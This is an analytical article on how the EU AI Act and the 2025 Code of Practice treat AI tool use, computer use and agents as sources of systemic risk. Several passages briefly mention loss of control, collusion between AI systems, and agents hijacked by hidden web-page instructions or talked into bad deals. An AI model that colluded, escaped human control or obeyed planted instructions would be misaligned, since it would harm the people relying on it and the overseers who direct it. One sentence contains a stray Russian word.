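# Tool use and computer use as a systemic risk factor under the EU AI Act

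## How tool use entered the AI Act, 2023–2024

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets common rules for artificial intelligence in the EU's internal market. The European Commission's 2021 proposal followed the pattern of EU product-safety law. A company's duties would depend on what its AI product was for, and would be heaviest in fields such as medical devices, hiring and law enforcement. Large language models fit that pattern badly because they have no single purpose. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the Act, describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned the negotiations towards such models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

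The legislators ended up with two sets of rules in one law, one for AI systems and one for general-purpose AI models. Both terms are defined in Article 3, which the European Commission reproduces in its online edition of the Act. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An AI system is the working product. GPT-4 is a model, for instance, and ChatGPT is a system with a model inside it. Recital 97, which the Commission quotes in its guidance, says a model needs "further components", such as a user interface, to become a system. The rules for systems depend on the context of use, while those for models apply whatever the model's eventual use, as the Commission's 2024 *General FAQ* explains.

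Tool use falls on both sides of that line. A language model by itself turns text or images into more text. To give it tools, a developer supplies descriptions of functions, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. The model can then produce a short structured request that names a function and its inputs. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as new input, and the model continues. Computer use is a form of tool use in which the functions are actions a person would take at a screen. The software sends the model a screenshot and the model returns a click or keystrokes, so almost any program with a window can serve as a tool.

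Suppose an engineer at a water company asks a model which valve to close so that a crew can repair a main, and the model names the wrong one. If the model can only answer, the engineer has a chance to check the answer against the network plan, and the mistake wastes only a minute. If the model is connected to the control software, the wrong valve closes and a hospital may lose its water before anyone reads the answer. The model and its error are the same in both cases, but in the second no person stands between the answer and its effect. The same connection would help a saboteur, who with only an answer would still have to find a way in and carry out the plan.

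The Act's rules for the most capable models address risks larger than a single accident like one closed valve. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale across the value chain (the companies that build on a model and sell the results). The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If hundreds of utilities ran the same model with the same fault and the same connection, the closed valve would begin to resemble a systemic risk.

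Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore moves whenever the best models improve, which is why Carey calls the definition recursive. The term "systemic risk" adds to the difficulty because it is borrowed from finance, where it means a cascade of failures inside a network of banks and markets. The Act's version also covers harm from the way a model interacts with society, which Carey considers far more diffuse and speculative.

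### Two mentions in one recital

The legislators explained how they understood these risks in Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* entry has three sentences. The first lists harms, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The second and third both mention tools, but in different roles.

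The second sentence lists access to tools as a factor in systemic risk. Systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and "are influenced by" misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its level of autonomy, "its access to tools", new or combined modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text and images), how the provider releases it, and the possibility of removing its guardrails.

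"Increase with", the phrase used for capabilities and reach, has a direction, while "influenced by", used for the series that includes tools, has none. The drafters may have chosen a neutral verb because the второй series mixes conditions that raise risk, such as misuse, with conditions that lower it, such as reliability, and no verb with a direction would suit them all. This explanation fits at least as well as the alternatives, which are that they ranked tools below capabilities or thought tools could also lower risk, as a search engine does when it makes a model's answers more accurate. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also names two properties of a model, capabilities and reach, and does not mention tools. The wording therefore reasonably supports the claim that tool access alone does not make a risk systemic, but it is a poor basis for concluding that tool access matters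 little.

The recital's third sentence lists tool use as a risk in its own right. According to the recital, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to several dangers, including "the effects of interaction and tool use", such as the capacity to control physical systems and to interfere with critical infrastructure. The other dangers listed include chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replication, harmful bias and disinformation. These are harms or dangerous abilities, whereas tool use is a means by which several of them might come about, so a model that broke into a power station's network would fall under both tool use and offensive cyber capabilities.

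### Where the wording came from

That oddity is older than the Act. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments that several AI companies made that July. One was to red-team new models, which means having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to give significant attention to five subjects. One of the five was the effects of "system interaction and tool use", and the only example given was control of physical systems. The document also includes a promise to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

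Three months later, the G7 issued such a code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, in which it asks developers to test for a longer list of risks. The European Commission published it on 30 October 2023 as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), describing it as voluntary guidance. The table compares the passages on tools.

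| Text | Place of tool use in the list | Phrase | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | An item of its own | "system interaction and tool use" | Control of physical systems |
| G7, October 2023 | Part of "Risks to health and/or Safety" | "system interaction and tool use" | Control of physical systems; interference with critical infrastructure |
| Recital 110, 2024 | An item of its own | "interaction and tool use" | Control of physical systems; interference with critical infrastructure |

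Recital 110 evidently derives from the list in the G7 code or a close copy of it. The White House text refers to barriers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code omits the comma after "design", leaving the meaningless "design acquisition", and Recital 110 has the same error. This shared error is better evidence of copying than similar worries would be, because many governments had the same worries in 2023. The recital and the G7 code, but not the American text, also include the danger of models "training other models" and a closing item about a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

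The earlier step, from Washington to the G7, is nearly as clear. The White House commitments and the G7 code both warn about cyber capabilities and add that these could have "useful defensive applications", which the recital does not mention. The American company Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, presented the code as building on the White House commitments. The code's route into EU law is also easy to explain. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, reported that the EU had taken part in the Hiroshima process with the seven governments, and the code was published less than six weeks before legislators reached a deal on the Act.

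The recital's third sentence takes its shape from the G7 code, which the EU drafters copied with changes. The code gave tool use as an example of a wider risk to health and safety, but the drafters kept the example and dropped the heading. They also cut the word "system" before "interaction", possibly because "AI system" has a fixed meaning in the Act, so the text no longer indicates what the model interacts with. However, the recital's reference to "unintended issues of control" over AI has no counterpart in either earlier text.

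Neither the American nor the G7 list includes tools as a factor. The closest parallels are elsewhere in the AI Act, in the provisions on classifying models, where the mention of tools has legal consequences.

### From the recital to the operative rules

Recitals are not binding, so a provider would not break the law merely by ignoring Recital 110. The Court of Justice of the European Union has consistently held that recitals can help interpret an article but cannot justify departing from it. The drafting convention reflects this by using "should" in recitals and "shall" in articles. Tools can therefore change someone's obligations only if an article or annex gives them a role.

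Article 51 sets out two ways a model can be classed as having systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* entry. The first is by having high-impact capabilities. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations on decimal numbers). The Commission's *Recital 111* entry explains that training computation was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the law took effect. The *General FAQ* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. Carey reports an estimate that about twenty-five models were above this threshold in 2025.

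The presumption does not account for most of what this history covers. Under Recital 111, the compute count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, all of which happen before deployment. Training a model to use a browser therefore adds to the total, but connecting a finished model to a browser does not, no matter how much this expands what the model can do.

Tool access is considered under the second route, in Article 51(1)(b). The Commission may designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, and it "shall take into account" the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the training computation,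 the modalities, the results of capability tests, the reach among businesses and the number of end-users. Point (e), on capability tests, includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

Recital 110 lists tool access separately from capabilities, as an outside influence on risk, but point (e) of Annex XIII includes it under benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities. If tool access is read as part of capability, the Commission has to assess how capable the model is with its tools attached, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

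An invented case shows how the route could work. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. That is 60% of the threshold, so the compute-based presumption does not apply. But suppose the provider offers the model to 12,000 registered businesses in the Union with a code interpreter, a browser and connectors to industrial control software, and that with these tools it completes long tasks about as well as the leading models do. The model would then be comparable to leading models on point (e), though ordinary in parameters, data and computation. Under point (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it is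 available to 10,000 registered business users. After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission could find equivalence and designate the model. Without the tools, the case for designation would rest almost entirely on the number of business users. Once the model was designated, the provider would have to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider could later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

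The Commission had this kind of model in mind by late 2024. Its *General FAQ* noted that a less advanced model can be a source of systemic risk too, and gave three possible reasons: its reach, its scalability and its "scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software that developers build around a model to give it tools, memory and the ability to work through a task in steps. The word is in neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII, and an FAQ cannot amend a regulation. But the Commission is the body that takes designation decisions, and the same document names access to tools among the criteria for them. (The European Commission went further in its later guidance on AI agents, where it wrote that tool use "can be decisive".)

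Carey uses a similar example to criticize the threshold. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations could pose a systemic risk once a company integrates it into critical infrastructure, while a model above the threshold might pose none. Carey therefore argues that the threshold gives no substantive guidance. That is too harsh on the Act as a whole, since designation exists to catch the models that the threshold misses. The complaint about Annex XIII is harder to answer, because the annex does not set out how to weigh its criteria against each other, and Recital 111 adds only that the Commission should make an "overall assessment". A provider with a small model and powerful tools therefore cannot tell in advance whether its model would be classified as posing a systemic risk.

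Annex XIII also leaves open whether "the tools it has access to" include tools supplied by a customer. In the invented case the provider supplied the connectors, but often a customer does so after buying access to the bare model. The legislators did foresee such connections. Annex XII lists what model providers must tell companies building on their models, including how the model "interacts, or can be used to interact" with outside hardware or software. This duty also applies to models without systemic risk, and it requires providers to describe the possible connections but not to assess their danger.

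The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 51 and the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities unchanged. The Commission can therefore still adjust the threshold and supplement the benchmarks under Article 51(3).

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, by either route, Recital 110 again has some practical effect. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", but the Act does not define a source. The closest thing to a definition was the recital's list of influences on systemic risk, which includes tool access, until the 2025 Code of Practice provided its own list.

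## What the Code of Practice requires when a model can use tools, 2025

The Act left the fuller list of sources of systemic risk to a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, oversees the code, which covers the types of systemic risk and, where appropriate, their sources. The Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs produced three drafts and published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

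The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and contains nearly all the provisions on tools. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each divided into "Measures", and has four appendices with the technical detail.

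### Status and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show in another way that it meets them. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty.

Article 55(2) gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a European harmonised standard. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The Commission could in principle accept that a signatory had followed every Measure on tools and still find a breach of the Act. Two academic papers, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025),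 overstate the benefit of following the Code by describing it as a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so that chapter has 22 signatories. Meta is not on the list. Eight names on an older copy of the Commission's page no longer appear, none of them a leading model developer. The chairs drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, so several of the 22 signatories probably have no model that it covers.

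### How the wording on tools changed

Tools were less prominent in the drafts than in the final text. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), first published on 19 December 2024, mentions them only under "Model affordances and deployment context". In the Code, an affordance is something that a model's configuration or setting allows it to do, as distinct from its own ability. The draft's separate list of capabilities includes autonomy, persuasion and long-range planning, but not tool use.

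| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at using tools | Not listed | Capability, "including 'computer use'" |
| Access to tools | Affordance | Affordance |
| Control of physical systems | Harm from it is an additional risk to consider | Capability |
| Access to critical infrastructure | Affordance | Affordance |
| Modalities, such as images and audio | Affordance | Capability |
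| Basis for risk tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, type of use, or a mixture | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, the chairs wrote that certain models used in "agentic AI systems" might later need an additional set of Measures. The final chapter has no such set, and its Measures mention AI agents directly only once, in an example of a safety mitigation. The example is techniques for making "ecosystems of AI agents" safer, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents. Agents otherwise come under the same rules as chatbots, although *Regulating AI Agents* points out that several of the Code's risk sources, such as collusion between AI systems, closely match the problems agents pose.

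### Capability, affordance and risk

Tool use appears twice in the final Code's list of risk sources, Appendix 1.3. Point 13 of the capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1 is "capabilities to use tools, including 'computer use'". Samwald and colleagues give the examples of interacting with outside hardware or software, application interfaces and user interfaces. Point 1 of the affordances in Appendix 1.3.3 is access to tools (including other AI systems), computing power, or physical systems (including critical infrastructure).

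The two entries separate a model's skill with tools, which is a capability, from its access to them, which is an affordance. A model that has practised on thousands of screenshots has the capability even if nobody has connected it to a computer. Giving an untrained model control of a mouse provides the affordance, though the model will probably use the mouse poorly. Changing the capability takes training, but a customer who could never retrain the model can often give it access to tools with a few lines of software. Listing both also combines the Act's two treatments of tools, in Recital 110 and in Annex XIII.

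Neither entry makes tool use a systemic risk. A systemic risk source, in the chapter's glossary, is a factor that "might give rise to systemic risk", alone or combined with others. Appendix 1.4 names the risks that every signatory must assess, and there are four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
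- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The drafters say they took account of the "international approaches" in Recital 110 when they chose these four risks, but they left out tool use, which the recital lists separately. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the choice as a compromise after a dispute over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. It considers the four risks to be largely traditional AI safety concerns. The second draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination.

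The Code moves tool use from the risks to the sources of risk. This separates means from harms, which the recital mixed, but it covers accidents less well. If hundreds of water utilities connected the same faulty model to their valves, the failure would fit none of the four risks well, because nobody would be attacking anything and the operators could still switch the model off. A signatory would have to find it through the more open process in Measure 2.1, which starts from broad types of risk, with major accidents and critical infrastructure among the examples, and then examines the sources of each candidate. Access to physical systems should come up at that point, but the provider decides whether the resulting risk is systemic, a choice it does not have for cyberattacks.

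### Testing, monitoring and reporting

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. The signatory records its reasoning in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office.

Tools matter most in the analysis, because a model tested without them can look harmless. A model that can't run code may write a plausible but faulty program for breaking into a network, and it has no way to test it. With a code interpreter, it can read the error message, correct the program and try again. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires "elicitation", technical work to bring out what the model can do, for example by adding tools, computing time or further training. The appendix sets two minimum standards.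 Testers must get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, and they must match the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

The expected use includes the provider's own product and any integration the provider has planned or considered. It also includes integrations that others use for similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells only access to a model therefore cannot test it solely as a text generator if it knows that customers of competing models routinely connect them to browsers.

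Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 calls for simpler evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that the provider chooses and justifies in its safety framework. These points may depend on time, training computation, stages of development, user access, computing power in use "and/or affordances". Adding a tool can therefore be a trigger, but providers are not required to make it one. A provider could define all its trigger points by date, but would then have to persuade the AI Office that this was appropriate.

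Measure 3.5 requires the provider to gather information about the model's capabilities, affordances and effects after release. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, and searches of software repositories, forums and known malware for patterns of use. If the provider builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in them. The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, unless the model is exempt as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

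Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as through "access to additional tools". Adding a calculator would be unlikely to count as a material change. For its most capable models, a provider must also send an update every six months, with exceptions such as when the capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

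### Adding desktop control to a chat model

A hypothetical provider released a chat model in November 2025 that answers questions and can search the web. In the Model Report, the provider accepted the risk of cyberattacks partly because a person would have to carry out every step the model suggested. In March 2026 the provider wants to add desktop control, which would let the model see the user's screen, move the mouse and type.

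Giving a model new tools does not create a new model for the purposes of the Code. According to the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, versions "with access to different tools" can be versions of the same model. But the model's affordances have changed, and so have its capabilities if the provider trained it to operate a desktop. More importantly, the argument that a person carries out every step no longer holds. The provider therefore has grounds to update the Model Report, and Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment with that update.

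Because the provider is making the change deliberately, it must finish both the assessment and the update before it offers desktop control on the market. The testers have to run the model with a desktop attached, and Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so the work could easily take a month. The provider does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. It might be able to reuse a test of what the model knows about pathogens, but it would need to redo the hacking tests with the new tool. If the results were unacceptable, the provider could offer the feature only to vetted users, or add other safeguards and assess the risk again.

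The provider could have avoided most of this delay by testing the model with desktop control in November. Appendix 3.2 required those tests if the provider was already considering adding the tool. A Model Report based on them might have justified the risk with desktop control included. The March launch would then not have undermined that justification, and Measure 7.6 would not have required a new assessment.

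The provider could instead argue that the new version is as safe as the old one. Under Appendix 2.2, a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new version must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and there must be no known difference, including in affordances, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Meeting these conditions would exempt the provider from outside evaluations and six-monthly updates, among other duties, but it would still have to update a Model Report whose reasoning had failed.

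If the provider adds tools without retraining the model, the exemption would not apply, even though both versions would get the same score on a written test of security knowledge and so appear to meet the benchmark condition. The new version can carry out an intrusion on a real computer, while the old one could only describe it. This is a different scenario and a foreseeable increase in risk. The benchmark result is also doubtful, because the provider must run the benchmarks under the Code's rules for model evaluations, which call for testing the model with the tools it is expected to use.

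The result would be different if the provider already sold a stronger model with desktop control, had assessed it fully and had given the AI Office its Model Report. That model could serve as the reference, and the weaker one might well be similarly safe. Appendix 2.1 also accepts as a reference any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. An older model with desktop control could therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

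### When another company adds the tool

Suppose the provider does not change its chat model, and a software firm buys access to it and writes the program that controls the desktop. Users get much the same product. The software firm has no duties under the chapter, which covers only providers of models with systemic risk. The model provider has made no deliberate change, so the rule about finishing the assessment before release does not apply.

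The provider still has duties, but they depend on what it could foresee and what it finds out. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) says in a recital that risk assessment should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which companies may integrate the model. In the Model Report, the provider must explain its assumptions about such integrations (Measure 7.3) and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail (Measure 7.2). If similar models were already controlling desktops in November 2025, and the provider knew it, the original tests should have included that use.

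If they did not, the software firm's product may later become a ground for an update, because Measure 7.6 also mentions material changes in a model's "integrations into AI systems". The provider then has a "reasonable amount of time" to make the update after it becomes aware of the grounds, and thousands of people might use the product in the meantime. The Code does little to guarantee that the provider will find out. The provider must document how others build on the model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of that information, and it must monitor a model inside a product only when the product is its own. A provider that serves the model from its own computers may notice the stream of screenshots, but one that has published the model's parameters for download may see nothing.

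### Risk tiers and tool access

Measure 4.1 has a weakness that affects both versions of the example. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory sorts models into tiers, and higher tiers call for stronger safeguards. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Other measures, such as risk estimates, are optional. Because tool access is an affordance rather than a capability, a signatory can define its tiers so that connecting a model to a new tool never moves the model to a higher tier.

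How much this matters depends on the earlier tests. If the provider tested its chat model without a desktop, adding one could raise the measured capability and move the model into a higher tier. If it tested the model with a desktop from the start, the tier would stay the same because it would already reflect what the model can do with the tool, and the provider would have needed the stronger safeguards from the first day. In both cases, capability tiers work reasonably well as long as the testing follows Appendix 3.2.

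Tiers defined by capability work badly when a model's skill stays the same but the harm it could cause grows. For example, a provider might take a model that can already operate any ordinary program and connect it to the control software of a hundred water utilities. Tests of the model's skill would show no difference, yet a mistake that used to spoil a spreadsheet could now cut off a city's water. The second draft would have let providers define tiers by harmful scenarios or type of use, and such tiers could have reflected the change.

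A defender of the final text can reply that the tier is only one part of the decision. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm and consider that estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They must add a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, which include access to critical infrastructure (Appendix 1.3.3). The connection to the utilities would also be a strong reason to update the Model Report. A water accident might fall outside the four risks in Appendix 1.4, and for such risks providers may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

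There is also a practical case for capability tiers. A provider can test a model's abilities before release, but it cannot list every machine a customer might later connect it to, so a tier based on connections could change with each new customer.

The reply shows that a provider may not ignore tool access, but it is less convincing on how much difference that access must make. In the Code's rule on the safety margin, the only example of a changing risk source is an improvement in capabilities, and the rule sets no minimum size for the margin. If two providers connected equally capable models to the same utilities, one could widen its margin and delay the launch while the other judged its existing margin sufficient. Both would have to explain their decisions in their Model Reports, and the AI Office would have to judge the explanations without a common scale for the danger a tool adds.

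## Whether rules for models reach agents: the debate of 2025 and 2026

The Code of Practice is written for providers of models, but most products that use tools are AI agents, which work towards a goal by taking in information and acting on it with little human help. An agent is normally a system rather than a model, and neither the Act nor the Code defines "agent". Researchers were asking how far a model provider's duties extend to agents before the drafters had finished the Code.

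The Future Society, an independent non-profit, argued in its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the Act covers agents. One of the report's two authors had presented a draft that April. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet defined an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding, such as access to external tools.

On that definition, the Act can apply to an agent twice. Chapter V puts duties on the company that provides the model, while Chapter III covers the company that provides the finished system and puts lighter duties on the deployer, the business or public body that uses it. Most of Chapter III applies only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of regulated products and systems intended for use in eight listed fields, including education, hiring and the courts.

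The wording of Article 55 supports applying the model rules to agents built on models with systemic risk. The article requires the provider to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "use" of the model as well as its development, and running a model inside an agent is one way of using it. Staes-Polet argued that a provider such as OpenAI has to consider both the agents it builds on its own model and those built by outsiders, such as AutoGPT, an open-source program that prompts a language model repeatedly until it has worked through a task. Staes-Polet also argued that the provider should be "held liable" in the second case too. The Act does not go that far. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects its duties, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act gives citizens no right to sue, so a person harmed by an agent would have to rely on another law.

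The Future Society asks model providers, system providers and deployers to take part in four kinds of measure, which the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook lists as risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. Staes-Polet gave model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and money. To identify risks, the model provider would map general pathways to harm, and the system provider would work out specific scenarios for its product. The deployer would do little more than fill in a form, even though it often decides which accounts and machines an agent can reach and so may know the most about the agent's tools.

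### The Commission's position

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an FAQ entry on its help site for companies, also concludes that the Act covers agents. The Commission writes that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate category. An agent will typically contain a model and count as a system.

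Annex XIII requires the Commission only to take a model's tools into account when deciding on designation, whereas the FAQ states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The FAQ does not specify which tools would matter or how well the model would have to use them, and gives no example of a model designated on this ground.

The Commission's FAQ also lists passages of the Code that deal with agents. The list includes access to tools, autonomous operation and long-term planning, but not point 13 of the capabilities, which names computer use. The omission has no legal effect, because the list only gives examples and the Code's wording still applies. However, a provider that relies on the FAQ may check which tools its model can access and overlook how well the model uses them.

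The Commission describes its views as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) quoted that phrase in April 2026 when it criticised the lack of guidance on agents, and the Commission has kept the phrase in a version that gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems. The AI Office's call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes a lot (a part that it can award separately) for evaluating the safety and security of agents. Such evaluations could give the Office its own evidence to compare with a provider's Model Report.

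### Who has to do what

Nannini and colleagues defend the decision not to define agents. They argue that legislators deliberately described AI systems by function so that the law would not need a new definition whenever the technology changed. An agent fits that description easily, since Article 3(1) covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, a law firm's guide, likewise treats agents as already subject to extensive regulation.

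This is a good answer to the claim that agents fall outside the Act, but it does not settle how the duties divide when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it.

| Party | Main duties that bear on tools | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | Since August 2025 for new models |
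| Provider of the agent | Manage risks, protect against attacks, design for human oversight | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep logs, assign competent people to oversee it | High-risk systems only, from the same dates |
| Supplier of a tool | Agree in writing with the agent's provider on information and assistance | High-risk systems only, from the same dates; free and open-source tools are exempt |

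Because the Act's duties take effect at different times, the model provider currently bears more responsibility than the division of duties suggests. Until December 2027, the Act requires little of an agent's provider or deployer beyond obeying the bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, disclosing the use of AI. For now, only the provider of a model with systemic risk has a broad duty to assess what an agent might do.

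Many agents will fall outside the heavier rules even after 2027. Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine categories and found that an agent's legal treatment depends on its field, its actions and the people it affects, because most agents share much the same design. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes, tests and deploys code usually is not, even though it may have access to a company's whole cloud infrastructure. The water company's agent that closes the wrong valve would probably be high-risk, since Annex III covers safety components in water supply.

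General-purpose agents may be harder to keep outside the high-risk category. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises an agent able to operate any office program would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer using it to sort job applications.

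The same paper objects that the Act puts only light duties on deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee and stop it, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put every such measure in place. The objection is sound, though a provider can narrow the gap by writing the measures into the instructions, which the deployer must follow. The paper also notes that companies that make only tools fall outside the Act's main categories, so their duties depend largely on contracts. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement for high-risk systems and expressly mentions suppliers of "tools", but this requirement does not cover an ordinary coding agent.

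Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist any attempt by outsiders to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) says that the Act's list of attacks reflects familiar threats and misses cases in which hidden instructions on a web page take over an agent. But the article's examples include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which arguably covers hidden instructions. The gap is again that the article covers only high-risk systems, which many browsing agents will not be.

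Gardhouse and Oueslati also wrote *Regulating AI Agents* with a third author, and Oueslati co-wrote *Ahead of the Curve*. Agreement among the three works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

### How far ahead a model provider must look

The hardest dispute concerns tools connected by someone other than the model provider. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model is in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular place. Its example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000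 and gave away a PlayStation.

Anthropic had made the model and knew what job the agent would do, but the paper argues that the researchers could not have anticipated how customers would talk the agent into bad deals. The losses were trivial and far from a systemic risk, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that good results in one workplace are weak evidence about results in another.

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the AI Office to explain what a provider must do about "foreseeable" integrations of its model into agents. The Code already answers part of this. It requires a provider to run tests that match the integrations it knows about, and also to look for information. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods for this in Measure 3.1, including market analyses, incident databases and forecasts of general trends. Under a recital, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates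 when they identify risks. When a signatory reviews its safety framework, normally every year, it must consider how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months.

These passages are easiest to reconcile if a provider has to foresee the kinds of tools its model will use, but not every installation. The provider of a model that can operate a desktop should expect customers to connect it to browsers, email and code. If several firms already sell connectors between similar models and industrial control software, the provider would find them in a market analysis and should test its model on a simulated control system. It could not foresee that one utility would give the agent an administrator's password and an outdated map of its valves. The utility and the agent's builder would be responsible for preventing those mistakes.

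Even under this reading, the Code does not specify how common a use must be before it is foreseeable, and Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number of risk scenarios in appropriate detail. A very strict reading would be unworkable for a model that can operate almost any program, while a very loose one would let a provider wait to consider each new use until it was widespread.

There is a practical argument for keeping much of the duty with the model provider. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that some safeguards work better in the model than in every product built on it. If a model is trained to refuse requests for prohibited content, agent developers don't each have to build the same filter. The paper calls the Code's approach to unreliable agents "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive", but cautions that the safeguards suit a single harmful request better than an agent that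 drifts into bad strategies over a long task.

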